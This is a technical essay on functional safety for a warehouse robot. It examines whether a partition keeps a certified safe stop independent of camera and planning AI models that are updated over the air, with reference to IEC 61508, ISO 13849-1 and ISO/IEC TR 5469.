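# Keeping a machine's safe stop independent of AI components that are updated over the air

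## Safe stops, learned components and remote updates

A safe stop is a function that brings a machine into a harmless condition when it endangers someone, and keeps it there. Engineers have built safe stops for decades, at first from relays and later from small programmable controllers, and they keep them simple enough to check thoroughly. Many machines that need a safe stop now also have learned components, which consist of software whose behaviour comes from trained parameters and the runtime that executes it. A learned component may, for example, find people in camera images or turn speech into commands. Makers often improve these components and send the new versions to machines already in use, which is called over-the-air updating.

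Engineers who change a safe stop normally have to analyze and test it again, and sometimes return to an outside certifier. But a perception model may change every month. Makers therefore use a partition, which is a boundary plus the mechanisms that enforce it, intended to keep the learned component from degrading the safe stop. They argue that if the partition holds, a new model cannot weaken the stop and nobody has to certify the stop again.

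### The example robot

A mobile warehouse robot illustrates the problem. Such robots carry goods and navigate on their own, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists driving into a worker among their hazards. The robot in this example moves pallets through aisles where people walk. A safety laser scanner sweeps the floor area around it, and a safety controller reads the scanner and can cut power to the drive motors. An AI computer handles the separate task of planning the route and setting the speed. It detects people and obstacles in camera images and follows spoken commands.

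All of this except the spoken commands is on the market. The MiR1200, an autonomous pallet jack from the Danish maker Mobile Industrial Robots, carries up to 1,200 kg and combines five colour cameras and a 3D lidar with its safety scanners, according to Machine Design's *AI-Powered Pallet Jack Detects Warehouse Obstacles*. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR1200 Pallet Jack Specifications* (2025) list three safety scanners, which together detect people all around the machine. According to Automated Warehouse's *Mobile Industrial Robots launches MiR1200 autonomous pallet jack*, an NVIDIA computer module processes the camera and lidar data, and the developers trained the system on 1.2 million images.

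The scanners and the cameras do not cover the same space. Mobile Industrial Robots warns in its *General safety precautions* for a pallet-carrying robot that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors and that they detect objects in a single plane. At any other height, only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors can detect an obstacle. A worse AI model for processing the camera images could therefore make the robot more dangerous, for example near an overhanging load, even though the safe stop works as before. The maker's argument applies only to the stop and does not address obstacles that the scanners miss.

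### Safe states and kinds of stop

The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. It takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. One robot has many safety functions. The example robot's safe-stop function consists of the whole chain from the scanner through the controller's logic to the contactors, the heavy switches that disconnect the motors.

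DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German statutory accident insurers to the main standard for machine controls, lists what a designer must now write down when specifying a safety function. The list includes the triggering event, the required reaction, the operating modes in which the function must be active, its interfaces with the ordinary control system, the conditions for a restart and the permitted response time. The response time matters a great deal for a partition, because a learned component could defeat the stop merely by delaying it past that limit.

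The example robot is in its safe state when it is standing still on a level floor with its motors unpowered and its spring-applied brakes engaged. ISO's *Robotics* (2020), the public draft of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, includes a note that some safe states last only as long as something continuously controls the equipment. For example, a two-legged robot that falls over when its motors lose power needs working software for as long as its safe stop lasts.

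Two kinds of stop protect people: emergency stops and protective stops. ISO 13850 (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2015) requires that a person can trigger an emergency stop with a single action, that it is always available, and that it overrides all other functions. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine moving. The standard allows an emergency stop to complement other safeguards but not to replace them. A protective stop is normally automatic, and it halts motion but keeps the program's place so that work can resume. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *Types of stop*, a robot that stops because its scanner has detected an object starts again two seconds after the object has gone, but after an emergency stop someone must release the button and press restart.

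An operator can also make an everyday, or operational, stop, for example by pausing a job on the screen. In Mobile Industrial Robots' *MIR 250 Technical Manual*, this stop comes through the ordinary robot interface, while the safety controller monitors the protective, emergency and manual stops. A spoken "stop" on the example robot is also an operational stop. A worker who shouts it and sees the robot halt may well mistake it for an emergency stop, but it depends on a microphone, a speech model and the AI computer, none of which is part of the safe-stop function.

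Stop categories describe what happens to a machine's drive power. In category 0, the machine loses it at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop because a robot arm may leave its programmed path while each joint brakes as fast as it can. In category 1, the machine brakes under power and loses power once it has stopped. In category 2, it brakes under power and keeps the power on, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which cites the US machinery standard NFPA 79. Makers of motor drives use other names for some of these categories. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equate "safe torque off" with category 0 and a timed "safe stop 1" with category 1.

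The choice of stop category changes how much the partition has to protect. A category 0 stop does not depend on the motor controller. In a timed category 1 stop, the motor controller brakes the robot. If the controller malfunctions, the power still goes off when the timer expires, but the robot will have travelled further than planned. Category 2 is the most demanding because the motors could move the machine at any moment, so a safety function has to monitor the standstill for as long as it lasts. The example robot uses category 0.

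### Random and systematic failures

As hardware wears out, a contactor can weld shut or a transistor can break down. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate over thousands of parts is fairly steady. These are random failures, and the usual defence is duplication. The *Safeguarded stop interface* on one of Mobile Industrial Robots' robots has two input pins that must both receive 24 volts before the robot can move. If either pin loses its voltage, for example because a wire breaks, the robot stops. If the two inputs differ for more than three seconds, the safety controller registers an error and the robot needs a restart.

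Duplication is vulnerable to two kinds of failure. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several parts that the designers had counted as independent, such as a voltage surge that damages both channels. A systematic failure, as ISO/IEC define it, follows deterministically from a certain cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. For example, if both channels run the same wrong rule, both fail together whenever the same conditions return.

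Software failures are systematic, and they worried safety engineers long before machine learning. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s. Engineers understood how relays worked, whereas software faults could stay hidden for long periods, and software was so easy to modify that an update might accidentally introduce new faults. The industry responded with strict development processes, and IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. Updating models over the air again raises the concern that updates might introduce faults, and these updates come much more often.

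Standards grade safety functions by how reliable they have to be. Machine builders mostly use performance levels (PL), from a to e, under ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. Both scales refer to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, and each occasion when it has to act is called a demand. The hourly scale applies to functions that face a demand about once a year or more often, a condition that a robot among pedestrians easily meets.

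| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

Mobile Industrial Robots' *Safety functions overview* lists personnel detection by laser scanner at PL d, with 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 1.4 million hours. The emergency stop has a rate of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸, low enough for PL e, yet the company rates it PL d. A low rate is not enough for a given grade, which also depends on the structure of the hardware, how well the system detects its own faults and the precautions against systematic failure. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists an emergency stop at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ with PL e and SIL 3, and a protective stop at 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ with PL d and SIL 2.

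These figures need careful reading as evidence for a partition. Lundteigen points out that PFH does not account for all types of failure, and that the effect of systematic faults often cannot be included in the calculation. The level itself sets how rigorously engineers must approach design and software. A learned component that disturbed the stop would cause a systematic failure, and the published figure of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ would be the same with or without that component.

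### What an update replaces

"Model update" suggests a new file of numbers. In practice an AI component has several layers, which Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, list from the application and the machine-learning framework at the top, through the model and its compiler, the calculation libraries and the executable machine code, down to the computing hardware. A remote update can replace everything above the hardware, and a release for the example robot might well contain:

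- new parameters for the vision or speech model;
- a new runtime, the program that loads the parameters, reserves memory and schedules the calculations;
- new drivers, the privileged code that operates the graphics processor, the cameras and the network;
- new thresholds, such as the confidence at which a detection counts as a person;
- new configuration, from camera filters to memory limits and network addresses.

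These items affect a partition very differently. New parameters in a model of unchanged size change the component's outputs but barely affect its use of the computer. A larger model generates more memory traffic, uses more electrical power and produces more heat. A faulty driver can write to memory it shouldn't access. Small changes to settings may matter too. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that changing the camera filters may affect how well the robot detects obstacles above or below the scanner's plane, and tells users to test the robot afterwards.

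NVIDIA advertised secure over-the-air updates as a feature of Nova Orin, its computer platform for mobile robots. Secure updates keep outsiders from sending the robot their own software. They do not guarantee that the manufacturer's own updates won't affect the safe stop, since a correctly signed driver can still be faulty.

Some makers keep the safety settings separate from the rest. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 HW 2.0 SW 2.x* lists the hardware version, the robot software and the safety system's configuration file as three separate items. For another robot, the company's *Safety configuration file* gives checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, for the safety controller and each scanner, so that an owner can check that nobody has modified the settings. However, the owner cannot tell from matching checksums whether a busy AI computer delays the stop.

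### Why makers want a partition

Without a partition, the learned component would be part of what has to work for the robot to stop. The maker would then have to show that the combination fails dangerously less often than, say, once in a million hours. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so the maker has no ready-made method for showing this. Testing is the obvious alternative, but demonstrating such a low failure rate would take a very large number of test hours.

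If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *p* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*pt*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a machine with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*pt*) = 0.05 gives *t* = ln 20 / *p*, or about 3/*p*. For a rate of one in a million per hour, the upper limit of PL d, this is about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 16 hours a day collects 16,000 hours a day and needs about 187 days. For PL e, the same fleet needs more than five years. One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, even if the true rate is below *p*.

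Operating hours count only towards the model that ran them, so the count restarts with each new model. With monthly releases, the fleet gathers 480,000 hours per model, which can bound the rate no lower than about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the range for PL b. More generally, ISO/IEC observe that continuously improving a model undermines the verification meant to demonstrate its safety, because the model's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

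Hours logged before a slight retraining probably count as some evidence for the new model, but it is hard to say how much. Failures that occur once in a million hours come from rare situations, where two models that agree on every ordinary image may differ without anyone noticing. A larger fleet helps more. Automated Warehouse reports an installed base of about 10,000 robots for Mobile Industrial Robots, and that many identical machines would gather 3 million hours in 19 days. However, the robots are not identical, and they would gather those hours around the people the stop is meant to protect. Releasing a model to a few machines first reduces that exposure but slows the collection of hours by the same factor.

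The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that test conditions match real use and that someone notices every dangerous failure. A failed safe stop goes unnoticed until a person steps in front of the robot or the controller's self-checks catch the fault, so hours of operation in an empty aisle are little evidence that the stop works.

A sound partition removes most of this burden. The evidence for the scanner, the controller and the contactors stays valid when the speech model changes, so the maker can release a new model after ordinary product testing alone. Because the partition avoids so much work, the claim that it is sound deserves close scrutiny.

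### The claim under test

Designers can build a partition through physical or logical separation, and the example robot could use either. With physical separation, the two sides run on different hardware and connect only at defined electrical or network connections. The parts list in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) fits this pattern, with a separate robot computer, safety controller and safe-torque-off contactors. With logical separation, both sides share a computer, and software and configurable hardware keep them apart. Designers typically use a hypervisor, which divides one computer among several operating systems, and memory protection, which blocks a program from addresses outside its own area. Logical separation removes the need for a second computer, its wiring and its power draw.

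In both designs, some signals have to pass between the two sides, and these form the permitted interface. On the example robot, the safety controller reports its stops to the AI computer, and the AI computer may send the controller a request to mute the scanner's protective fields while the robot docks at a pallet. Interference is any effect outside that interface that one side has on the other's data, timing or resources.

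The maker's claim is that a new model cannot weaken the safe stop. It holds only if all four of these statements are true:

1. No fault in hardware that the two sides share can defeat the stop.
2. The learned component does not interfere with the safe-stop function.
3. Nothing that passes through the permitted interface can do harm.
4. The update itself cannot alter the safety side.

Each of these four kinds of independence can fail while the other three hold. A surge in a shared power supply may damage both channels of the safety controller, even if the software works correctly. On a shared chip, a larger vision model may use so much memory that it delays the stop by a few critical milliseconds. A correctly formatted request to mute the protective fields may arrive while someone is standing beside a pallet. An installer may also write a new safety configuration along with the new model.

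Physical separation helps most with the second statement and a good deal with the first. It helps much less with the third, since a separate controller can receive the same ill-timed request over a cable. For the fourth, its value depends on how the update travels. According to Mobile Industrial Robots, owners read the safety devices' checksums by joining the robot's own network and searching for the devices with a configuration program, so the scanners and the safety controller can be reached from that network. If the AI computer is also on that network, the maker still has to show that no update can use the same route to change them.

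## What the standards say about separation

Most separation rules in the safety standards apply to any software, learned or not, that shares a machine with a safety function. They mainly concern two parts of the maker's claim: that the learned component does not interfere with the safe stop, and that nothing harmful passes through the permitted interface. ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds a scale for how close an AI component is to a safety function.

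### The default rule in IEC 61508

The most general rule is in IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). If software performs both safety and non-safety functions, designers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can demonstrate adequate independence between the two. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, places this rule among clauses 7.4.2.5 to 7.4.2.10. Similarly, if software performs safety functions at different SILs, all of it must meet the highest SIL unless the designers can show independence.

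Suppose the example robot runs its stop logic and its vision model on one computer, and the stop has to meet SIL 2. The maker must then show that the two are independent. Without that evidence, even if the computer is partitioned, the model, its runtime, the graphics driver and every monthly release must also meet the SIL 2 software requirements. ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

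The 61508 Association tells assessors that adequate independence requires separation of all resources, including memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the data structures that the operating system allocates in advance. Designers must show either that independence is complete or that they control every violation of it, and they must document their reasoning. Logical separation will usually need the second option. For example, two programs on one chip may have to share a path to memory, which designers can accept if they limit how long the sharing can delay the stop.

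### Independence in space and time

Annex F of IEC 61508-3 offers techniques for preventing software elements on a single computer from interfering with one another. IEC (2010) marks the annex as informative, meaning that it gives advice but sets no requirements. Malm, Vuori and colleagues explain the annex's two central terms in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications*, a 2011 report from the Finnish research centre VTT. Spatial independence means that no element changes data used by another, and especially that no ordinary element changes a safety element's data. Temporal independence means that no element makes another malfunction by taking too much processor time or locking a resource they both need.

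The annex names five sources of interference. On a robot that ran everything on one computer, they might look like this:

- **Shared memory:** a faulty camera driver overwrites the latest scanner reading.
- **Shared devices:** the vision program reserves the network port through which the scanner reports.
- **Shared processor time:** the speech model keeps the processor busy past the deadline for a stop.
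- **Communication between elements:** the route planner passes on an outdated speed, and the stop logic uses it.
- **Consequent failures:** a division by zero in the vision program crashes the stop logic as well.

The annex suggests measures against spatial interference such as hardware memory protection, separate virtual memory for each process and code analysis. It suggests fixed schedules, strict priorities and time limits against temporal interference. A design needs both kinds of measure, because a program confined to its own memory can still take processor time that other programs need.

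Malm and colleagues note that the list of sources is not exhaustive, and they assume a single-core processor. An AI computer typically has several cores and a graphics processor, all of which may compete for the same memory. A larger vision model can then slow the stop logic without taking any of its processor time or locking anything. A maker who checked only the five sources could miss this effect, although the broader requirement to separate all resources still covers it.

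Separate hardware removes most of the problems of a shared computer. According to Malm and colleagues, independence is greatest when each element has its own processor, memory and sensors and the elements do not communicate. The example robot falls short of this because its safety controller and AI computer exchange signals, so assessors also have to examine those links. The 61508 Association lists lost, inserted, reordered, corrupted and delayed messages as risks, along with a receiver mistaking an ordinary message for a safety message.

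Separate hardware also costs more per machine. Malm and colleagues note that software-based separation pays off in mass production, because copying software is cheaper than copying hardware. For one-off machines, separate hardware may be cheaper because it makes the software easier to develop. Frequent updates probably strengthen the case for separate hardware. If every release on a shared computer needs new evidence of independence, the maker pays that development cost each time.

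### The machinery standards

Machine builders mostly work with ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, which use different methods to achieve the same risk reduction. Both distinguish application software, which the builder writes for a particular machine, from embedded software, which comes with a bought component. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 covers embedded software in clause 7.3 (formerly 4.6.2) and application software in clause 7.4 (formerly 4.6.3). IEC 62061, whose current edition dates from March 2026, covers software design in clauses 8.3.2 and 8.4.2.

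ISO 13849-1 has a separation rule for application software that applies when a single component runs both safety-related and ordinary programs. Designers must write the two in different function blocks, which are self-contained pieces of program with fixed inputs and outputs, and connect them by well-defined data links. They must also not logically combine ordinary and safety signals in any way that could lower the integrity of the safety signal. The third edition gave an OR gate as its example of a forbidden combination. DGUV's overview of the main changes in the fourth edition lists no change to this rule.

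Malm and colleagues describe what a well-defined data link might look like. The ordinary program should pass values to a function in the safety program, which checks each value before storing it, rather than write directly to a variable that the safety program uses. Such checks catch impossible values but not plausible values sent at the wrong moment. For example, the function would reject a route planner's request for a speed of 90 metres per second, but it would accept a request for 1.5 metres per second even if someone had just stepped into the aisle.

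The machinery standard IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable subsystems, such as systems on a chip, which fall under the general standard, IEC 61508. A maker who wants to partition one chip between the stop and the vision model therefore has to use IEC 61508, but one who buys a certified safety controller can treat it as a finished subsystem and stay with the machinery standards.

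### An OR gate that holds off a stop

Suppose the safety controller lets the motors run while the signal *enable* is 1. The scanner's signal *S* is 1 when its protective field is clear and 0 when something is in it. The AI computer sends an ordinary signal *A*, which is 1 when the cameras detect nobody. Loose plastic film keeps triggering the scanner, so a programmer decides that either signal being 1 is enough and writes *enable* = *S* OR *A*.

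| Scanner (*S*) | Cameras (*A*) | *S* OR *A* | *S* AND *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear) | 1 (clear) | run | run |
| 1 (clear) | 0 (person) | run | stop |
| 0 (person) | 1 (clear) | **run** | stop |
| 0 (person) | 0 (person) | stop | stop |

The OR gate is dangerous when the scanner detects a person the cameras have missed. The robot keeps driving, even though the scanner, the controller and the contactors all work as designed. The partition may also work correctly, with no corrupted memory or delay, because the signal arrived through a link the designers provided.

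A chain of subsystems can have no higher performance level than its weakest member, according to a report on ISO 13849-1 by IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers. The OR gate makes the cameras and the vision model part of the chain. They have no performance level, so the stop no longer has one either. As a hypothetical example, if someone enters the protective field once an hour and the cameras miss one person in 10,000, the stop fails about 10⁻⁴ times per hour. This is about 136 times the rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that Mobile Industrial Robots lists for its scanner-based detection, and too high even for the lowest performance level, PL a.

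With an AND gate, the ordinary signal can cause extra stops but cannot prevent one. But a robot that halts every few minutes for no reason gives workers a motive to defeat its safety functions, and DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimize such motives. The choice of AND also assumes that 1 means "run". If 1 meant "stop", OR would be the safe gate and AND the dangerous one. A reviewer therefore has to work out how each combination affects the stop, rather than just search the program for ORs.

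A robot sometimes has to suppress its stop. The example robot mutes its protective fields while docking because the scanner would otherwise treat the pallet as an obstacle. This makes *enable* = *S* OR *M*, where *M* is the muting signal. The third edition of ISO 13849-1 covered muting among the safety functions, so *M* needs sufficient integrity. If *M* is just a request from the AI computer, the design has the same flaw as before. It is better to use *M* = *R* AND *P*, where *R* is the request and *P* is a signal from a safety-rated sensor that the robot is at a pallet station. A false request in the middle of an aisle then has no effect. A request at the station can still come while someone is standing beside the pallet, so the designers have to deal with that case separately.

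### Usage levels for AI components

None of these rules distinguishes AI models from other software. Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI components on two scales. The first, usage level, depends on the component's role. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A model detects people and triggers the stop |
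| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the contactors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model plans routes through busy aisles |
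| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An assistant answers questions about stock |

ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. Each person who enters the protective field places a demand on the example robot's stop. The route planner cannot change how the scanner works, but it can raise the demand rate by sending the robot where more people walk.

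A higher demand rate may make the design of the stop inadequate. According to DGUV, designers must include the demand rate when they specify a safety function. Some stops, called Category 2, have a single channel and rely on automatic tests to detect faults. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, unless a test takes place at the moment of demand and prevents the hazard. A robot that tests such a stop once an hour and faces one demand a week meets this condition, with 168 tests per demand. If a new planner raised the rate to two demands a week, there would be only 84 tests per demand, which is too few, even though the safety controller had not changed.

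Level D requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", and a note gives separation through a sandbox or a hypervisor as an example. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what its designers allow. Both techniques provide segregation, but a planner in a perfect sandbox can still steer a robot towards people. A maker who cites the hypervisor as proof of level D has therefore addressed at most the segregation half of the condition. ISO/IEC define neither "sufficient segregation" nor "behaviour control" in their list of terms.

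The second scale is the AI technology class. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but additional requirements and methods can cover what they lack. No known methods are enough for class III. A single component can contain several classes. ISO/IEC suggest that the C++ libraries beneath a neural network may belong to class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III.

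ISO/IEC combine the two scales in a table. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts suffice for every class. At all other levels, class II needs an additional set of requirements, and class III has no known solution. Only level D permits online learning, in which a model keeps learning during use. At the other levels, the model must learn offline, during development. A model that the maker retrains in the laboratory and releases each month seems to meet this condition, though each release counts as a new product of development. A robot that adjusts its own parameters in the warehouse would have to be at level D.

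### Three designs for the robot

The first design adds a voice assistant that tells workers where goods are stored and has no influence on where or how fast the robot drives. If the assistant runs on its own computer, level D is easy to justify, except for shared items such as the battery. If it shares a computer with the stop logic, the maker must first show that the hypervisor keeps the two separate. Once the assistant accepts driving commands, it can also change the demand rate.

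The second design is the basic layout of the example robot, with a separate safety controller for the stop. By ISO/IEC's example, the route planner belongs at level C, and physical separation does not change that. To argue for level D, which the maker would probably prefer, the maker would have to control the planner's behaviour. For instance, the safety controller could enforce a speed limit, and the designers could show that the stop meets its target even at the highest demand rate any planner could cause.

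A published design for refuelling ships with hydrogen raises the same difficulty. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe an AI system that forecasts how leaking gas will spread and shows the forecast to human operators. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI system to level D because the shutdown is independent of it. But the AI system is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, which lowers the demand rate, so level C seems to fit better. The choice matters because Flehmig and colleagues mention online updating as an advantage of level D.

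The third design, at level A1, replaces the scanner with a learned model that detects people in the camera images and triggers the stop. The partition argument does not apply, because the model is part of the safety function and every new model changes the stop. The maker can at most protect the model from other software.

ISO 13849-1's relief for standard components probably does not cover a camera detector, even one paired with a different kind of sensor. According to IFA, the 2015 edition let builders use standard industrial components up to PL d without evidence about their embedded software, provided that two channels used different technologies. The relief does not extend to application software, and a model trained for this particular robot is hard to regard as the embedded software of a standard component. A more promising option is to keep the scanner and add the camera detector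 through an AND gate. The detector can then only add stops, and level C explicitly includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

### Objections to the scheme and the standards still to come

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA criticized the classification scheme when it was still a draft, expected to appear in mid-2022. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They welcomed the draft's material on AI-specific risks but objected to both scales.

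They objected that the usage levels do not reflect the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A planner for a robot that carries 1,200 kg and one for a small document cart would both be at level C. This matters less at level A1, because the machinery standards already set higher performance levels for more dangerous machines. A component at level C has no performance level, so nothing in the scheme makes up for the missing risk assessment.

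Steimers and Bömer criticized the technology classes for depending only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, not on the features of the technology itself. They pointed out that the report was written because those standards lacked AI content. They thought that the draft's section 8, which deals with characteristics such as complexity, would be a better basis for classification. The version published in 2024 still has both scales. It includes a note that the factors in clause 8 are highly relevant to the classification, but no rule for deriving a level or class from them, so the objection largely stands. This does not affect level D, where the class makes no difference, but the maker of a robot at level C has no clear way to tell class II from class III.

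A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. It will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements, whereas a technical report contains only information. The part with application examples is at the committee draft stage, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues write that no standard yet exists for incorporating AI into safety-critical systems.

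IEC 61508 is also under revision. According to KAN, the 2022 draft made no provision for AI. The 2010 edition remains current, and the March 2026 edition of IEC 62061 still refers to it. For now, makers have to justify a partition next to a learned component under the 2010 software rules.

### Conformity as evidence

If a partition conforms to IEC 61508-3, the designers have looked for interference, taken measures against it and documented why they consider the measures sufficient. This is useful because it gives an assessor specific claims to check, but the quality of the analysis can vary widely. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) noted that the standard requires an analysis to establish non-interference, then asked "how is it established that it is done well?"

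The standard's informative Annex C partly addresses this by distinguishing three levels of rigour, which the 61508 Association reproduces with examples. R1 requires no objective acceptance criteria or only limited ones, as in field trials or black-box tests that rely on judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as measured test coverage. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The recommended minimum is R1 for SIL 1 and 2, and R2 where available for SIL 3.

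The maker of a robot whose stop must meet PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, can therefore follow this recommendation with the weakest kind of evidence. The maker might run the robot for a few weeks with the vision model under load, see no late stops and conclude that the partition works. That run gives little evidence about rare delays or about next month's larger model. To support the claim about updates, the maker needs an upper limit on the delay that any permitted model can cause, and must show that the stop still meets its response time at that limit.

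## Hardware analysis of physical separation

When the safe stop has its own hardware, an engineer can check much of the partition from a wiring diagram. The engineer looks for any part of the AI computer on the path from the scanner to the motors, and for anything the safe stop and the AI computer share besides the permitted interface.

### From the scanner to the motors

On the example robot, a stop takes four steps:

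1. Someone steps into the protective field. The scanner compares the measured distance with the field stored in its own memory and switches off the voltage on two output wires.
2. The safety controller reads both wires. Its program, which runs from its own memory, switches off two outputs.
3. Those outputs had been holding two contactors closed. Springs now open the contactors, and the motors lose power.
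4. The brakes lose power too, and their springs clamp them shut.

Step 3 achieves safe torque off, which means the drive no longer has the power to produce torque. Some drives do this electronically, by blocking the signals to their power transistors. Safe torque off does not slow a moving robot, so the example robot also needs the brakes.

The two contactors are in series, so either one can cut the power. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* explains that such systems should have two separate switches because, if a single part combined the two channels' decisions, its failure would defeat the redundancy. A contactor can still weld shut, and the controller typically detects this only when it tries to open the contactor. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, therefore report that contactors need to be tested at least once a year for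 PL d and at least once a month for PL e.

A model file is a set of numbers in the AI computer's storage. To prevent the stop, it would have to change the field stored in the scanner, change the controller's program or keep current flowing to the contactors. It can do none of these if the wires between the AI computer and the safety hardware carry only status reports and a muting request that the controller checks. This reasoning does not depend on what the model has learned, how large it is or whether it works, so an engineer can check it once, and it remains valid for later models as long as the wiring and the interface stay the same. But if the AI computer can reach the scanners over the robot's network, the maker has to rule out that route separately.

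### What two computers still share

Operators of chemical plants have long separated process control from emergency shutdown. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) distinguishes four degrees of separation. Air-gapped systems share no network, engineering software or workstation, and often come from different suppliers. Interfaced systems add a simple data link. Integrated systems have separate controllers on a common network, sometimes with a common workstation. In common systems, one controller does both jobs. The example robot is interfaced if its two sides exchange only a few signals by wire, and integrated if they share the robot's network.

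A mobile robot also has only one battery and one body, so its two computers may share a good deal:

| Shared item | How it could weaken the stop | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A surge damages both channels of the safety controller | Separate converters with overvoltage protection |
| Cooling | The AI computer overheats the safety controller | Separate housings, or a stop at high temperature |
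| Sensors | The AI computer alters the scanner's settings while reading its data | A one-way copy of the data |
| Network | Camera traffic delays a safety message | Direct wires, or a stop when a message is late |
| Brakes | Routine braking wears out the linings | Routine braking with the motors, plus brake tests |
| Service port | A technician's tool writes to both sides | Separate tools and access rights |
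| Design team | One engineer makes the same wrong assumption on both sides | Separate designers and test procedures |

A complete loss of power is harmless here because it opens the contactors. According to *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), one EU requirement for machines is that losing the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. Surges, voltage dips and heat are more worrying because they can damage a controller or make it malfunction while the motors still have power.

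A new model can also affect separate hardware through heat. Suppose both computers are in a sealed housing that warms by 0.5 °C for every watt released inside it. If a larger model makes the AI computer draw 40 watts more, the safety controller becomes 20 °C hotter. According to Hauke and colleagues, databases of component failure rates generally assume reference conditions, such as 40 °C, and users can correct the rates for other temperatures. A maker who tested only with the old model would have corrected them for the wrong temperature. It is better to limit the AI computer's power in hardware and test the safety controller at that limit, since the result then covers every later model.

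Contactors wear out with use. Lundteigen defines B10D as the number of operations after which 10% of a component's test population has failed dangerously. If B10D is one million and the robot makes 130 protective stops a day, the contactors reach B10D after 21 years, just beyond the 20-year service life that Hauke and colleagues describe as the usual assumption. A new route planner that doubles the number of stops halves that time to ten and a half years, so the maker has to replace the contactors early even though the partition has no fault.

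### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers use dependent-failure analysis to find cascading and common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes another's. For example, a short circuit in the AI computer can pull down the safety controller's supply voltage. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several parts fail, as when water leaks into the housing and damages both channels of the controller.

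The safe stop has two channels, and the beta factor, β, is the share of one channel's dangerous failures that have a cause that also disables the other. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ, common causes disable both at a rate βλ. The AI computer is not a channel, because the stop does not need it. It matters only as a possible common cause, for instance if it produces a surge that damages both channels.

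Hauke and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to calculate β precisely for a specific control system. IEC 61508-6 has a detailed points system for estimating it, with results between 0.5% and 10%. ISO 13849-1 shortens this to eight measures, shown here with the points from its 2015 edition:

| Measure against common causes | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
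| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Physical separation between the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and similar overloads | 15 |
| Protection against other conditions, such as vibration and humidity | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Failure analysis during design | 5 |
| Training of designers | 5 |

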